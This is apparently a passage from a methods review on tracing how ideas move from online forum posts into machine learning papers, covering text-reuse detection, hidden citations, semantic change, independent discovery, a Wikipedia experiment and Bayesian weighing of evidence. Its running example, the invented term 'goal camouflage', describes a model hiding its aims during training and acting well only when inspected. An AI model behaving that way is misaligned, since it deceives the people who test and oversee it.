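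News articles are a useful comparison because reporters often cover the same event independently. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) made two kinds of copy from 200 articles: lightly edited reprints and rewrites by three language models. MinHash linked 92 per cent of the reprints to their originals, but none of the rewrites. Of 150 pairs of real articles that MinHash had matched, 27 were false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Deleting lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised precision from 0.82 to 0.97, so anyone tracing posts should probably remove website boilerplate too.

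Embedding similarity was almost as high for independent reports of one event as for rewrites. Metales and colleagues also measured the share of names in the later article that were missing from the earlier one. A rewrite adds few new names, while an independent report usually includes some. This measure separated language model rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98, but it identified only 17 per cent of the articles that real newsrooms had derived from a common source. Methods that succeed on artificial rewrites may therefore fail on ordinary borrowing, in which people add their own material. This is a serious concern for tracing posts into papers, because a researcher who turns a post into a paper adds experiments, datasets and references.

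A newer approach tries to measure dependence on a source instead of resemblance to it. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, use a language model to calculate how probable a suspicious document P is, first alone and then after the model has processed a possible source S:

Gain = log p(P | S) − log p(P)

If P reused material from S, the model should predict P better after processing S, even if the wording has changed. Dividing this gain by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that the model predicts one at a time) makes long and short documents comparable. Guo and colleagues checked the measure on 300 pairs by replacing parts of the true source with unrelated news text. The gain for reused passages rose steadily with the amount of true source left, while the gain for new passages stayed near zero.

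On pairs from the 2025 PAN data, the method had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.97. However, about 70 per cent of the pairs in that data involved reuse. If the test pairs had the same mix, the method must have flagged roughly a fifth of the pairs without reuse. A version of it did far better on pairs of news articles about the same event, flagging two of 1,600 (0.125 per cent).

A tracer who shortlisted ten posts for each of 4,000 papers would have 40,000 pairs, and in nearly all of them the paper presumably didn't draw on the post. The test would falsely flag about 50 pairs at the news rate and about 8,000 at the arXiv rate. The arXiv rate is probably the better guide, since the arXiv pairs are also technical texts on related subjects. Another problem is that the language model may have been trained on well-known posts. Supplying such a post again could improve its predictions very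 little, so the gain would be too small even if the paper drew on the post.

### Posts and machine learning papers

No published study appears to have used any of these methods to search for text shared between forum posts and machine learning papers. Kirchner and colleagues embedded both kinds of text, but only to map the field. The texts are available and exact matching takes little compute, so most of the work would be inspecting the results.

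A search for shared wording would best start with papers from before 2023, when few authors had a capable language model to rewrite their drafts. Long matches would be easier to find in those papers, and their number would be easier to interpret, because a drop in matches after 2023 might only mean that more authors were using models to rewrite their drafts.

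## Can a concept's name and meaning be traced back to a post?

A tracer can often follow a concept's name back to an early post, because authors who rewrite an argument usually keep its technical terms. Following the meaning is harder, because people rename ideas and reuse old names for new ideas. Either search ends at the earliest document in the collection, which may not be where the concept began.

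### Following a name

A concept lineage is the sequence of documents through which people introduced, renamed, changed and adopted a concept. The simplest way to reconstruct one is to start with the name and list its variants. For example, the list for "goal camouflage", a made-up term for a model hiding its aims during training, would include "camouflaged goals", "camouflaging its goals" and any abbreviation. It would also include synonyms that authors mention in passing, such as "objective masking" in the phrase "objective masking, also known as goal camouflage". The list usually grows during the search, because each new document may contain another variant.

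The tracer then searches posts, comments and papers for every variant, sorts the results by date, and reads the earliest ones carefully to check whether they use the name for the same concept. An old paper on military robots, for example, might use "goal camouflage" to mean hiding a target.

It helps to record separately when the idea first appeared, when the name first appeared, and when someone first used the name for that idea. These dates can be years apart. Each is only the latest possible date, since the collection may be missing an older document. Because authors can edit posts, the tracer should also look for a copy saved close to the date shown on the post.

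The remaining work is to find the later papers that mention the concept and record whether each one cites the post, a later paper, both or neither. Links in footnotes count, and so do acknowledgements, though acknowledgements are worth recording separately. Papers that share an author with the post should also have their own group.

### Hidden citations in physics

Earlier researchers followed single terms such as "Nash equilibrium" by hand. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) automated the process for physics to count hidden citations on a large scale.

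They started with the full text of 708,484 physics papers from arXiv and a database of the works those papers cited. They took the 10,000 most cited works and removed one, an article titled "hep-th" that the database wrongly listed as a reference in every paper from the arXiv category of that name. For each of the other 9,999, they collected the passages that cite it.

They expanded abbreviations, deleted common words such as "the", and reduced the remaining words to their stems. Each run of words between two deleted words became a phrase. They discarded single words, kept the 100,000 most distinctive phrases, and looked only at the three phrases before each citation. This produced about 3.6 million pairs of a phrase and the work the author cited just after it.

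Meng and colleagues next used latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model. It assumes that the phrases around citations to a given work come from a mixture of hidden topics, and that certain phrases are more likely in each topic. The program assigns every pair a topic, then repeatedly revises these assignments so that phrases that often precede citations to the same works end up in the same topic. They used 2,000 topics and 1,200 rounds of revision.

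They then calculated two proportions:

- P(topic | phrase) = the share of a phrase's occurrences that belong to the topic
- P(paper | topic) = the share of the topic's pairs that cite the paper

A phrase counted as a "catchphrase" of a topic if at least 95 per cent of its occurrences belonged to that topic. A paper counted as a founding paper if at least 5 per cent of the topic's pairs cited it. For example, "quantum discord", a measure of quantum correlations, occurred 1,919 times, and 1,916 of those occurrences (99.8 per cent) belonged to one topic. Of that topic's 9,742 pairs, 2,091 (21.5 per cent) cited a particular paper from 2001. To be cautious, the team required the lower end of each estimate's 95 per cent interval to meet the threshold. They also excluded books and review articles.

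The strict threshold for phrases excludes general terms such as "quantum mechanics", which don't refer to any one discovery. The loose threshold for papers allows a topic to have several founding papers, and an author who cites any of them is counted as having credited its source.

Finally, the team searched all the full texts for the catchphrases. If a paper contained a catchphrase but cited none of the topic's founding papers, they counted that as a hidden citation.

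The method found 343 topics (353 according to the supplement) and 880 founding papers. Two specialists each reviewed ten random topics and named the paper they considered most fundamental to each. The algorithm had included that paper in 18 of the 20 cases.

On average, a founding paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, but the ratio varied widely. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations per explicit one, while on Meng and colleagues' fitted curve, a topic with 5,000 explicit citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones. A minority of extreme cases probably raises the average. Meng and colleagues call their figures for individual papers provisional because they had to use a formula to divide each topic's hidden citations among its founding papers.

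To see how citation habits change, they calculated the probability that a paper mentioning a concept also cites its source:

p(cite | mention) = papers that mention the concept and cite its source / papers that mention the concept

This rate fell by about 20 per cent in relative terms over the 20 years after a topic's first founding paper, so a rate of 50 per cent would drop to about 40 per cent. The estimate comes from only 127 topics. arXiv opened in 1991, so the team couldn't follow older topics from the start, and they left out topics whose catchphrase was in use noticeably earlier than the supposed founding paper.

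The rate was also lower for topics that more papers mentioned, with a correlation of −0.61. Meng and colleagues infer that authors feel less need to cite a widely discussed discovery. They may well be right, since obliteration by incorporation would predict this. But some of the correlation is arithmetic, because the rate is calculated by dividing by the number of mentions.

### Credit that goes to a later work

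Much of the missing credit goes to later works on the same subject. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined in detail, about 60 per cent of the papers with a hidden citation cited another arXiv paper that did cite a founding paper. The most common substitute was a review co-written by people who had also written founding papers, for a correspondence between theories of gravity and quantum fields, and two books, for a method of simulating many interacting particles.

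When an idea is new, there is nothing to cite except its source. Twenty years later there are reviews, textbooks and improved versions, and one of these is often more useful to the reader. When the team counted both direct and indirect citations, the share of papers mentioning an idea that also gave some credit for it rose over time instead of falling.

That rise may exaggerate how much credit authors intend to give. The number of papers that cite a founding paper grows every year, so a new paper becomes more likely to cite one of those citing papers for some other reason. The team checked that references drawn at random from arXiv almost never led to the founding papers, but a fairer comparison would have drawn references from papers on the same subject.

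### Names that come later than ideas

Of the 880 founding papers, 694 (78.8 per cent) don't contain any of the catchphrases in their title or abstract. Meng and colleagues found arXiv copies of 435 founding papers, and 191 of these (44 per cent) don't contain a catchphrase anywhere in the text, so other people must have supplied the names. In about a quarter of cases the catchphrase includes researchers' names, and authors rarely name discoveries after themselves.

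A post may explain an idea at length without naming it, and a commenter or a later paper may then name it. A search for the name would find the comment or the paper but miss the post. Among the 435 physics papers with available text, a search for the catchphrase would have missed nearly half of the sources.

The team repeated their physics analysis on a smaller set of papers from computer science, which is closer to machine learning. They found 206 topics and 432 founding papers, with catchphrases that included "generative adversarial net". They report patterns much like those in physics.

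### The same measure for a post

The definition of p(cite | mention) works just as well when the source is a post. Suppose that a post introduced "goal camouflage", that someone later published a paper about it, and that 400 papers by other people name the concept. Of these, 120 cite the post, 180 cite only the later paper, and 100 cite neither. Then:

- p(cite the post | mention) = 120/400 = 30%
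- p(cite only the later paper | mention) = 180/400 = 45%
- p(cite neither | mention) = 100/400 = 25%

Counting only direct citations, 70 per cent of the papers have a hidden citation to the post. Whether that description is fair depends on whether the later paper cites the post. If it does, a reader of any of the 180 papers can reach the post in two steps, and 75 per cent of the papers credit it directly or indirectly. If it doesn't, only 30 per cent credit the post, and readers of the 180 papers can't reach it through the later paper's references.

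Splitting the papers by date gives more information. The invented totals might break down like this:

| When the paper appeared | Papers naming the concept | Cite the post | Cite only the later paper | Cite neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the later paper | 80 | 60 (75%) | 0 | 20 (25%) |
| After the later paper | 320 | 60 (19%) | 180 (56%) | 80 (25%) |
| Total | 400 | 120 (30%) | 180 (45%) | 100 (25%) |

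Here the share of authors who cite nothing stays constant, and citations to the post fall sharply because authors switch to the paper once it exists. In real data, a rising share in the last column would instead suggest that the term had become common knowledge.

Many forum terms appear in only a handful of papers, so the simple percentage of those papers that cite the post is unreliable. Meng and colleagues add one half to the number of citing papers and one to the number of mentioning papers before dividing. If four papers name a concept and none cites the post, the result is 0.5/5, or 10 per cent, instead of zero. With 400 papers, the adjustment makes almost no difference.

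These percentages don't measure the post's influence. Some of the 400 papers may mention goal camouflage only to dismiss it, and others may have taken a great deal from the post. The percentages also depend on the list of variants, because a paper that uses the idea under a name not on the list isn't among the 400.

The original method would handle this case badly. It could only choose founding papers from the 9,999 most cited works in its database, or from the top 5,000 for computer science. A post that isn't in the database can't qualify, however many authors link to it. If the later paper had enough citations, the program would treat it as the founding paper and count every paper that cited only the post as a hidden citation to it, even though those papers had cited the right source. The method also discards single words, which rules out terms such as "corrigibility", an AI system's openness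 to correction.

The easiest solution is to drop the topic model and keep the counting. A person chooses the name and the post, and the program searches full texts for mentions and links. This works only for concepts that someone already suspects came from a post, but it prevents the program from crediting the wrong document on its own.

### When the name changes

Psychologists have long had a version of this problem with personality questionnaires, where two scales may measure the same trait under different names, or different traits under the same name. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, looked for both cases in 4,452 questionnaire statements grouped into 459 scales. They embedded the statements and the trait names separately, and averaged the statement embeddings within each scale. They compared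 embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

They flagged 164 pairs of scales with similar content but different names, and 340 with similar names but different content. In one pair, a "happiness" scale and a "forcefulness" scale both measured self-confidence and self-doubt.

For posts and papers, the equivalent of a scale would be the passages that define a term. Two terms with similar definitions and unrelated names may be one concept that somebody renamed. However, the number of pairs flagged depends heavily on the thresholds, and Wulff and Mata chose theirs partly by assuming there are between 5 and 100 distinct traits. Many of their pairs with similar content also shared identical statements, so text matching would have found some of them without embeddings. Definitions written independently could be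 harder to match.

A concept may also reach a paper as a claim, without a name or definition. Li (*Tracing the Genealogies of Ideas with Large Language Model Embeddings*, 2024) searched for Charles Darwin's claims in roughly 150,000 nineteenth-century nonfiction books and academic publications. The method turns every sentence into an embedding and compares each sentence of a chosen book, such as *On the Origin of Species*, with every sentence in the collection. Li treated a cosine similarity above 0.95 as a probable quotation, above 0.90 as a sign of indirect influence, and above 0.85 as speculative.

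Nobody has labelled which Victorian sentences came from Darwin, so Li couldn't calculate precision or recall and instead checked the results against history. Books by Darwin's correspondents had more matches than other books, and books on biology and geology had more than books on chemistry or political theory. This is encouraging, but biologists would write sentences resembling Darwin's even if they had never read him.

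Li's examples show what each threshold catches. A quotation about insect larvae destroying pine trees scored 0.97 despite many scanning errors. Two explanations of why Darwin chose the term "natural selection" scored 0.92. At 0.85, the method matched Darwin's "inextricable web of affinities" with a sentence about a web of human lives from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. Both sentences in the 0.92 match contain the words "natural selection", so it doesn't show that the method can recognise a concept under a new name.

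The method would also need changes to work on forum posts. Li removed sentences shorter than 45 words, reasoning that they seldom contain a complete argument. This cutoff suits Victorian prose but would delete most of a typical post. Comparing short paragraphs instead of sentences would probably work better.

### When the meaning changes

A word's meaning sometimes changes. In machine learning, "alignment" used to refer mostly to matching words between a sentence and its translation. If forum users adopted a new meaning several years before paper authors did, that meaning may have come from the forum.

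Models of semantic change are designed to detect such leads. They use word embeddings, which represent single words based on the words that tend to appear near them. When a word starts to appear near different words, its embedding changes.

Soni, Klein and Eisenstein (2021), in *Abolitionist Networks*, applied this to ten newspapers from 1827 to 1865, during the campaign against American slavery. They built word embeddings that varied by date and newspaper, and used them to find words whose meanings had changed. For each change and each pair of newspapers, they measured how far one led the other in adopting the new meaning, and kept only the leads that were unlikely to be due to chance. They combined hundreds of these changes into a network. The *Provincial Freeman* and *The Lily*, both edited by women, often led the others.

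A tracer could apply the same method to a forum and arXiv instead of newspapers. Using dated posts and papers, it would list the words that took on a new meaning in one outlet before the other. But a lead wouldn't prove influence, because the new meaning may have reached both outlets through conference talks or a blog missing from the collection. Word embeddings also need many examples, so a term that appears in a dozen posts a year would give unreliable results.

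A related method scores individual documents. Soni, Lerman and Eisenstein (2019), in *Follow the Leader*, used 2.4 million computer science abstracts. They trained one embedding model on the oldest 500,000 and another on the newest 500,000, and listed the 1,000 words whose meanings had changed most. For every use of such a word w in a document, they compared how well the two models predicted the words nearby:

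Score for w = sum of log [P_new(nearby word | w) / P_old(nearby word | w)]

If the new model gives a nearby word a probability of 0.02 and the old model gives it 0.005, that word adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the score. A document's overall score is the highest score among its changed words, adjusted for the average and spread among documents from the same year. A positive result means the document used some word in a more modern way than was typical that year. One high-scoring paper from 2010 used "android" for Google's phone software, when the word still usually meant a humanlike robot.

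Abstracts in the top quarter by this score had about twice the expected citations of those in the bottom quarter, after the researchers allowed for age, length, number of authors and several other factors. Soni and colleagues don't claim that modern usage causes citations. They point out that an important method may be cited because it is useful and spread its vocabulary as a result.

This method is convenient for tracing posts because it can score documents that are in neither training set. A tracer could train both models on papers and then score posts. A 2016 post that used a word the way papers did in 2023 would be worth following up. The tracer should compare its score with those of other 2016 posts, since posts and abstracts differ in style.

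However, the score measures how closely a document anticipates later usage, not its effect, so a post that nobody read could score as highly as one that everyone read. The method also handles only single words, so it can't score "goal camouflage" as a unit. Abbreviations cause trouble too, because unrelated terms can share initials. "SSD", for example, went from meaning a sum of squared differences to meaning a solid-state drive.

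Other models compare whole vocabularies. Soni, Klein and Eisenstein describe a study which found that the most influential patents, judged by citations and market value, used words unlike those of earlier patents and similar to those of later ones. A similar analysis of speeches from the French Revolution identified influential speakers by how much their topics differed from those of earlier speeches and resembled those of later ones. Vocabulary can also mislead when an outside event changes what everyone writes about at once. After the release of a popular new AI model, the first post to mention it would look highly influential just for being early.

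Language models might eventually do more of this work. *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 1,961 reference lineages from ten scientific fields. It tests whether a system can identify which parts of an idea persist, change or disappear between papers, and whether it can tell a real lineage from a set of papers that merely share a topic. Embeddings handle this last distinction worst. A tracer would still need to test such a system on lineages that include posts, where sources are less formal and citations less complete.

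### When the post repeats an older paper

The earliest post that a search finds may restate an earlier paper. Forum users read research papers and may describe a result from memory without linking to the source. The paper may also come from another field, such as economics or control theory, that uses a different name for the concept, so a search for the forum's term wouldn't find it.

The physics study had the same difficulty even with a large database. In some topics, the catchphrase was in use more than a year before the earliest founding paper identified. Meng and colleagues attribute this partly to older papers that the model or the data had missed. The model also couldn't produce a catchphrase for the Schrödinger equation, which dates from 1926, because so many authors who mention it cite more recent work. Someone tracing an idea through machine learning papers could easily make the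 same mistake and settle on a well-known post instead of an earlier source because so many people link to the post.

Automated search can help find the older paper. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a public test in which systems receive a social media post that mentions a study without linking to it, and must find the study among 10,000 candidates. Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) built the winning system, which they describe in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*. Its embedding model selects 100 candidates, a second model reorders them, and a large language model chooses the best of the top ten.

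A system scores 1 point for ranking the right paper first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if the paper is below fifth place. The system averaged 0.76 across posts in English, German and French. In the team's development tests on English posts, word matching alone scored 0.43 and the embedding model 0.66. Informal descriptions therefore seem to leave out much of the paper's vocabulary, but a good system can usually still find the source.

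Every post had a source, as in the PAN plagiarism tests. A forum post may not have one, so the results would again be only candidates. A social media post about a study also usually reports a particular finding, whereas a theoretical forum post may take only a general argument from an older paper.

Some of the best evidence is easier to get. The post may link to an older paper, and commenters often point out earlier versions of the idea. Searching papers from before the post for a plain description of the idea, without the forum's name for it, also helps. For goal camouflage, a researcher might look for work on how employees or regulated companies change their behavior during an inspection.

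Even if an older paper contains the same idea, machine learning researchers may have learned it from the post. A later paper that includes what the post added, such as the name, a new example or an application to neural networks, probably drew on the post or on something derived from it. If the later paper includes only the original argument, that could have come directly from the older paper.

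## How can influence be told from independent invention?

A blog post's similarity to a later paper doesn't prove that it influenced the paper, because both writers may have been reacting to the same event. When a company releases a new language model, several people may notice the same odd failure in the same week and think of the same explanation. One may post it that evening, while another spends eight months on experiments before publishing a paper. The two writers may also have read the same earlier paper and seen the same obvious next step.

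In 2023, a blogger and a team at Meta published nearly the same method for increasing the amount of text a language model can process, about a week apart.

### Simultaneous discovery

Merton, the sociologist who described obliteration by incorporation, also argued that if one scientist had not made a major discovery, another soon would have. He had 264 historical cases of several people making the same discovery, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later gathered 1,434. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched for more by computer, starting with 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced an earlier work, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the older one. When several papers displaced the same work, Li and his colleagues treated them as versions of one breakthrough. For instance, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reformulated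 Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in 1936 and 1937.

Citations can't establish that two discoveries were independent, though. They also give the example of the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently in 1953, the year James Watson and Francis Crick published their paper. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished results and acknowledged them only vaguely. In citation data, this case of poorly credited influence looks like independent invention.

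*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) searches for papers that later research builds on in the same way. It examines the ten landmark papers on which its measure and an older citation measure disagreed most. All ten involved either independent discoveries of the same thing or one study split across two publications. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) identifies "twin papers" from the same year that other authors repeatedly cite side by side, though some twins cite each other. Neither method would work well for posts, because both need many citations.

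A long gap between two versions of an idea doesn't prove influence either. *Re-inventing Willis* lists repeated discoveries of the branching process, a mathematical model of how family names die out and chain reactions grow. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot described it in the 1840s, Francis Galton and Henry Watson in the 1870s, and several others between 1922 and 1944.

Geography can sometimes rule out influence. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), the Bernoulli numbers appeared in a book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Both men were already dead by then, and neither could plausibly have read the other. Distance does not rule out influence between two machine learning researchers with internet access.

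### An experiment with Wikipedia

One way to rule out common causes is to choose at random which texts become public. A common cause, such as a new discovery, should then affect papers related to the published and unpublished texts about equally.

Thompson and Hanley, in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran a randomised experiment in chemistry. They listed topics from textbooks and courses at universities such as Harvard and Cambridge. Wikipedia already covered 93 per cent of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47 per cent of the master's-level ones, so they chose missing master's-level topics. PhD students wrote 43 articles of about 240 words each, for $100 an article. Thompson and Hanley grouped the articles by author, branch of chemistry and type of topic to keep the two halves similar. In January 2015, they put a random half on Wikipedia and held back the rest.

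Wikipedia's editors sent some articles back for rewriting and merged others into existing pages. Thompson and Hanley ignored these changes and analysed every article by its original text and upload date, because nobody could know what the editors would have done to the withheld articles. The pages containing the uploaded articles averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

They compared all 43 articles with papers in 50 leading chemistry journals. The "before" papers came from the six months leading up to the upload, and the "after" papers from a six-month window that began three months later. They represented each text by its word counts, giving rarer words more weight, and calculated cosine similarity as a percentage. Their estimate is a difference in differences:

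Effect = (uploaded after − uploaded before) − (withheld after − withheld before)

The averages in the latest version work out as follows:

| Wikipedia articles | Similarity to papers before (%) | Similarity to papers after (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 1.489 | 1.497 | +0.0075 |
| Withheld | 1.482 | 1.457 | −0.0255 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0.0330 |

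Without the withheld articles as a control group, the effect would have seemed less than a quarter of its estimated size, because chemists' interests move on and papers gradually become less like any fixed text. Observational data can also make the effect seem too large, because a breakthrough may prompt both a new Wikipedia article and many papers.

Thompson and Hanley's estimate of Wikipedia's influence on research papers has changed between versions. In the first version (2017), they estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one in every 300 words of related papers. In 2018, they reported an effect of 0.12 percentage points (standard error 0.036), which they estimated was equal to about one meaningful word in 830. The latest version, revised in August 2019, reports 0.033 points (standard error 0.010) and omits the estimate in words.

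The 2018 and 2019 figures describe the same experiment on different scales. Thompson and Hanley changed how they measured similarity, partly by excluding very common words such as "the", and the starting level fell from about 11.2 per cent to 1.5. The effect is about 1 per cent of the starting level in the 2018 version and 2 per cent in the latest. "One word in 830" is no longer the paper's finding, but both estimates are a little over three standard errors from zero, so there is still evidence of some effect.

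The latest version replaces the word count with a rough estimate that each uploaded article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. The estimate is based on the 4 per cent of papers most similar to the article, where the effect was clearest. A 7 per cent increase in their number is converted into 41 papers from one publisher, Elsevier. That figure is then scaled up to all publishers, assuming that they were affected equally.

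Thompson and Hanley also estimated the effect on each part of a paper:

| Part of the paper | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Introduction | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Methods | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Results | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Conclusion | 0.015 | 0.008 |

They report a significant effect in every section except the abstract, although the effect in the methods is only weakly significant. Their significance levels fit one-sided tests, however. Under the more usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, only the effects in the introduction and results are significant. They suggest that chemists used Wikipedia more to place their work in context than to design experiments. That is plausible, but timing could also explain the low estimate for the methods, because a paper published within nine months of the upload may describe experiments planned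 much earlier. The estimates for the introduction and methods are also too imprecise to be sure that they differ.

A second wave, in November 2015, used 45 articles on econometrics, the statistics of economic data. It largely failed because the articles received only about 100 views a month. The 2018 version of the paper reported no significant average effect (0.070 points, standard error 0.052). The latest version reports a significant one (0.022, standard error 0.008), but Thompson and Hanley still call this wave underpowered and leave it out of their main results.

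The new econometrics result is a little suspicious. The effect is two thirds the size of the chemistry effect in percentage points, and over a third of its size relative to the starting level, even though the econometrics articles had about 2 per cent as many views. Economics journals also publish more slowly, so few authors would have had time to read an article and use it. The standard errors may be too small. The chemistry analysis has 850,604 pairs of texts, but Thompson and Hanley randomised only 43 articles, and the usual corrections for this often understate uncertainty with so few articles. A permutation test could check this by reshuffling the "uploaded" and "withheld" labels thousands of times and counting how often an effect this large arose by chance.

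### What Wikipedia can tell us about blogs

Despite these doubts, the chemistry wave is the best available evidence that public writing can change papers that don't cite it. *A Study of Citations to Wikipedia in Scholarly Publications* (Tomaszewski and MacDonald, 2016) found that only about 0.01 per cent of the journal articles it examined from 2002 to 2015 cited Wikipedia. Counting citations would therefore have missed nearly all of any influence Wikipedia had on them. The same could be true of blogs, which authors also seldom cite.

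The result does not show that new ideas move from blogs into papers. The Wikipedia articles summarised established chemistry, so a reader may have taken a convenient explanation or a reminder from them instead of an original idea. The effect is also an average over many papers, and Thompson and Hanley say they can't identify any particular paper as influenced.

The size of the effect cannot be carried over to blogs either. Few posts get 4,400 views a month for two years. But a forum post on alignment may reach a large share of the people who write papers on its subject, while many visitors to a chemistry page are presumably students, so the effect per reader could be larger for the post.

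The Wikipedia articles may also have led some readers to cite the original research. In the latest version's main models, papers referenced in the uploaded articles received about 91 per cent more citations than those referenced in the withheld ones, though the difference was not significant in a simpler model. If the effect is real, some researchers who learned of a finding from Wikipedia credited its discoverers but not Wikipedia. When a blog or forum post introduces a new idea, there is no earlier paper to cite instead.

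### Papers shared by influencers

When researchers can't randomise, they can look for a chance event that had a similar effect. Thompson and Hanley describe how Phillips and colleagues studied a 1978 strike at the *New York Times*. During the strike, reporters still wrote stories about papers from a medical journal, but the newspaper didn't publish them. By comparing papers that reporters chose before and during the strike, Phillips and colleagues could separate the effect of publicity from the reporters' skill at choosing important work. Published coverage in the newspaper raised a paper's citations by 73 per cent in the first year.

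Another option is to compare similar papers. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who share new machine learning papers with large audiences on X (formerly Twitter). They matched each shared paper with an unshared one on nine characteristics, including year, venue, topic and the authors' prominence. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

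Both men may simply choose better papers to share. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared the peer review scores of shared and unshared papers in the 939 pairs that had scores, and found no significant difference. They also used the scores to correct for hidden differences in quality. For shared and unshared papers separately, they subtracted the percentage with high review scores from the percentage that were highly cited, then compared the two results. Sharing still appeared to raise citations, though by less than before the correction.

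This correction works only if whatever attracts influencers to a paper affects its citations and review scores equally, which seems doubtful. A paper that releases useful software might get ordinary scores but many citations, and an experienced influencer would probably spot it. Weissburg and colleagues also cite two randomised trials in which tweeting about papers had no significant effect on citations. They point out that machine learning researchers use X much more than researchers in other fields, so tweeting could still affect citations in machine learning.

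The study measures attention to papers by their citations, so it can't detect uncited use of ideas from posts.

### Evidence in a single case

Finding out whether one paper used one post requires evidence about the particular people and texts involved, because studies of averages can't show what happened in a single case.

A tracer should first establish access, meaning that the paper's author could have read the post in time. A comment by that author beneath the post, or a link to it in their other writing, is excellent evidence. Forum membership alone is much weaker. Under the "inverse ratio rule" in American copyright law, stronger proof of access reduces the similarity needed to prove copying. The legal scholars Balganesh and Menell consider the rule analytically sound but say it has confused courts. The confusion is understandable, since even certain access doesn't prove copying. For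 example, most alignment researchers could have read most posts on the Alignment Forum, so access there is little evidence that a particular post influenced a paper.

A shared distinctive error is better evidence of influence than a shared correct statement. Two correct descriptions of a dataset will agree anyway, but two authors are unlikely to give the same wrong number of images by chance. According to *Plagiarized Errors and Molecular Genetics*, publishers of directories deliberately include false entries so that they can recognise copies.

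*Theory of citing* (2011) and an earlier paper by the same authors, *Read before you cite!*, use repeated errors to detect copying in reference lists. One well-known paper had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints. A reference can be misprinted in roughly 10,000 ways, so the other 151 were almost certainly copied. This doesn't show whose reference list each author copied, and an error shared by a post and a paper may also come from a third text.

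Shared unusual notation is similar evidence of influence, but usually weaker. It would be strong evidence if a paper and an earlier post used the same arbitrary letters for five new quantities, but not if both used θ for a model's parameters, as almost everyone in machine learning does.

Drafts can provide decisive evidence for or against influence. Many researchers write in shared documents that save every version. If a draft from before the post already contains the idea, the post can't be its origin, though it may still have affected the wording. If the idea first appears in the draft two days after the author commented on the post, influence is very likely. Grant applications, slides and dated code can be used in the same way.

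An acknowledgement thanking the post's author is strong evidence of contact, but the thanks may be for help with something else. The lack of one is only weak evidence against contact, because acknowledgements are voluntary and usually short.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps. It is best to ask the paper's author how the project began before mentioning the post, since mentioning it may shape the answer. An admission is usually convincing because the author gives up some credit by making it. A denial is harder to interpret, because people can remember an idea but forget where they read it, and then sincerely believe it was their own. The legal scholar Buccafusco argues that copyright law's idea of independent creation rests on outdated psychological assumptions about memory and creativity.

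### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule can combine such evidence. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds of influence before considering a particular clue, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

Posterior odds = prior odds × P(clue | influence) / P(clue | no influence)

Suppose a post introduced "goal camouflage", the invented term for a model hiding its aims during training. A later paper describes the same idea under another name. Given the dates and the author's forum account, a tracer judges the odds of influence to be 1:4, or a probability of 20 per cent. The tracer then notices that both texts compare the model to a restaurant that cleans its kitchen only when the inspector's car is outside. The tracer estimates a 30 per cent chance of finding this comparison in the paper if its author drew on the post, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 30/5,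 or 6:

Posterior odds = 1/4 × 6 = 1.5

Probability = 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%

The restaurant therefore makes influence more likely than not, though far from certain.

The next clue might be that both texts call safety tests "inspections". Anyone who uses the restaurant comparison will probably talk about inspections, wherever they got it, so the second likelihood ratio must be estimated only among authors who use the comparison. If 90 per cent of those who drew on the post say "inspections", and 75 per cent of those who didn't, the ratio is only 1.2, and the odds rise to 1.8:1, or 64 per cent. On its own, the word might have a ratio of 6, as the first clue did, but multiplying by 6 again would count much of the same evidence twice and give odds of 9:1, or 90 per cent.

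"No influence" must also include the possibility that the post and the paper share a source. Suppose that, if the paper's author did not draw on the post, there is a one in five chance that both authors took the restaurant from the same magazine article. In that case, the chance of finding the restaurant in the paper is again 30 per cent. The overall chance without influence is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10 per cent. This lowers the likelihood ratio from 6 to 3 and the probability of influence, using the restaurant alone, from 60 per cent to 43.

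The prior odds depend on how the tracer found the pair. In a computer search of thousands of posts and papers, perhaps one candidate pair in 100 involves influence. With prior odds of 1:99, the same likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability of influence to only about 6 per cent. Such large searches produce many striking coincidences, so a match found this way needs much stronger evidence than one where the paper's author is already known to have read the post.

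All these probabilities are judgements, because nobody has measured how often independent authors in machine learning choose the same example. The probability of influence would be 79 per cent if the 5 per cent in the original calculation were really 2 per cent, and 33 per cent if it were 15 per cent. A tracer should therefore report a range. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption matters most and where more evidence would help.

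### A randomised study of posts

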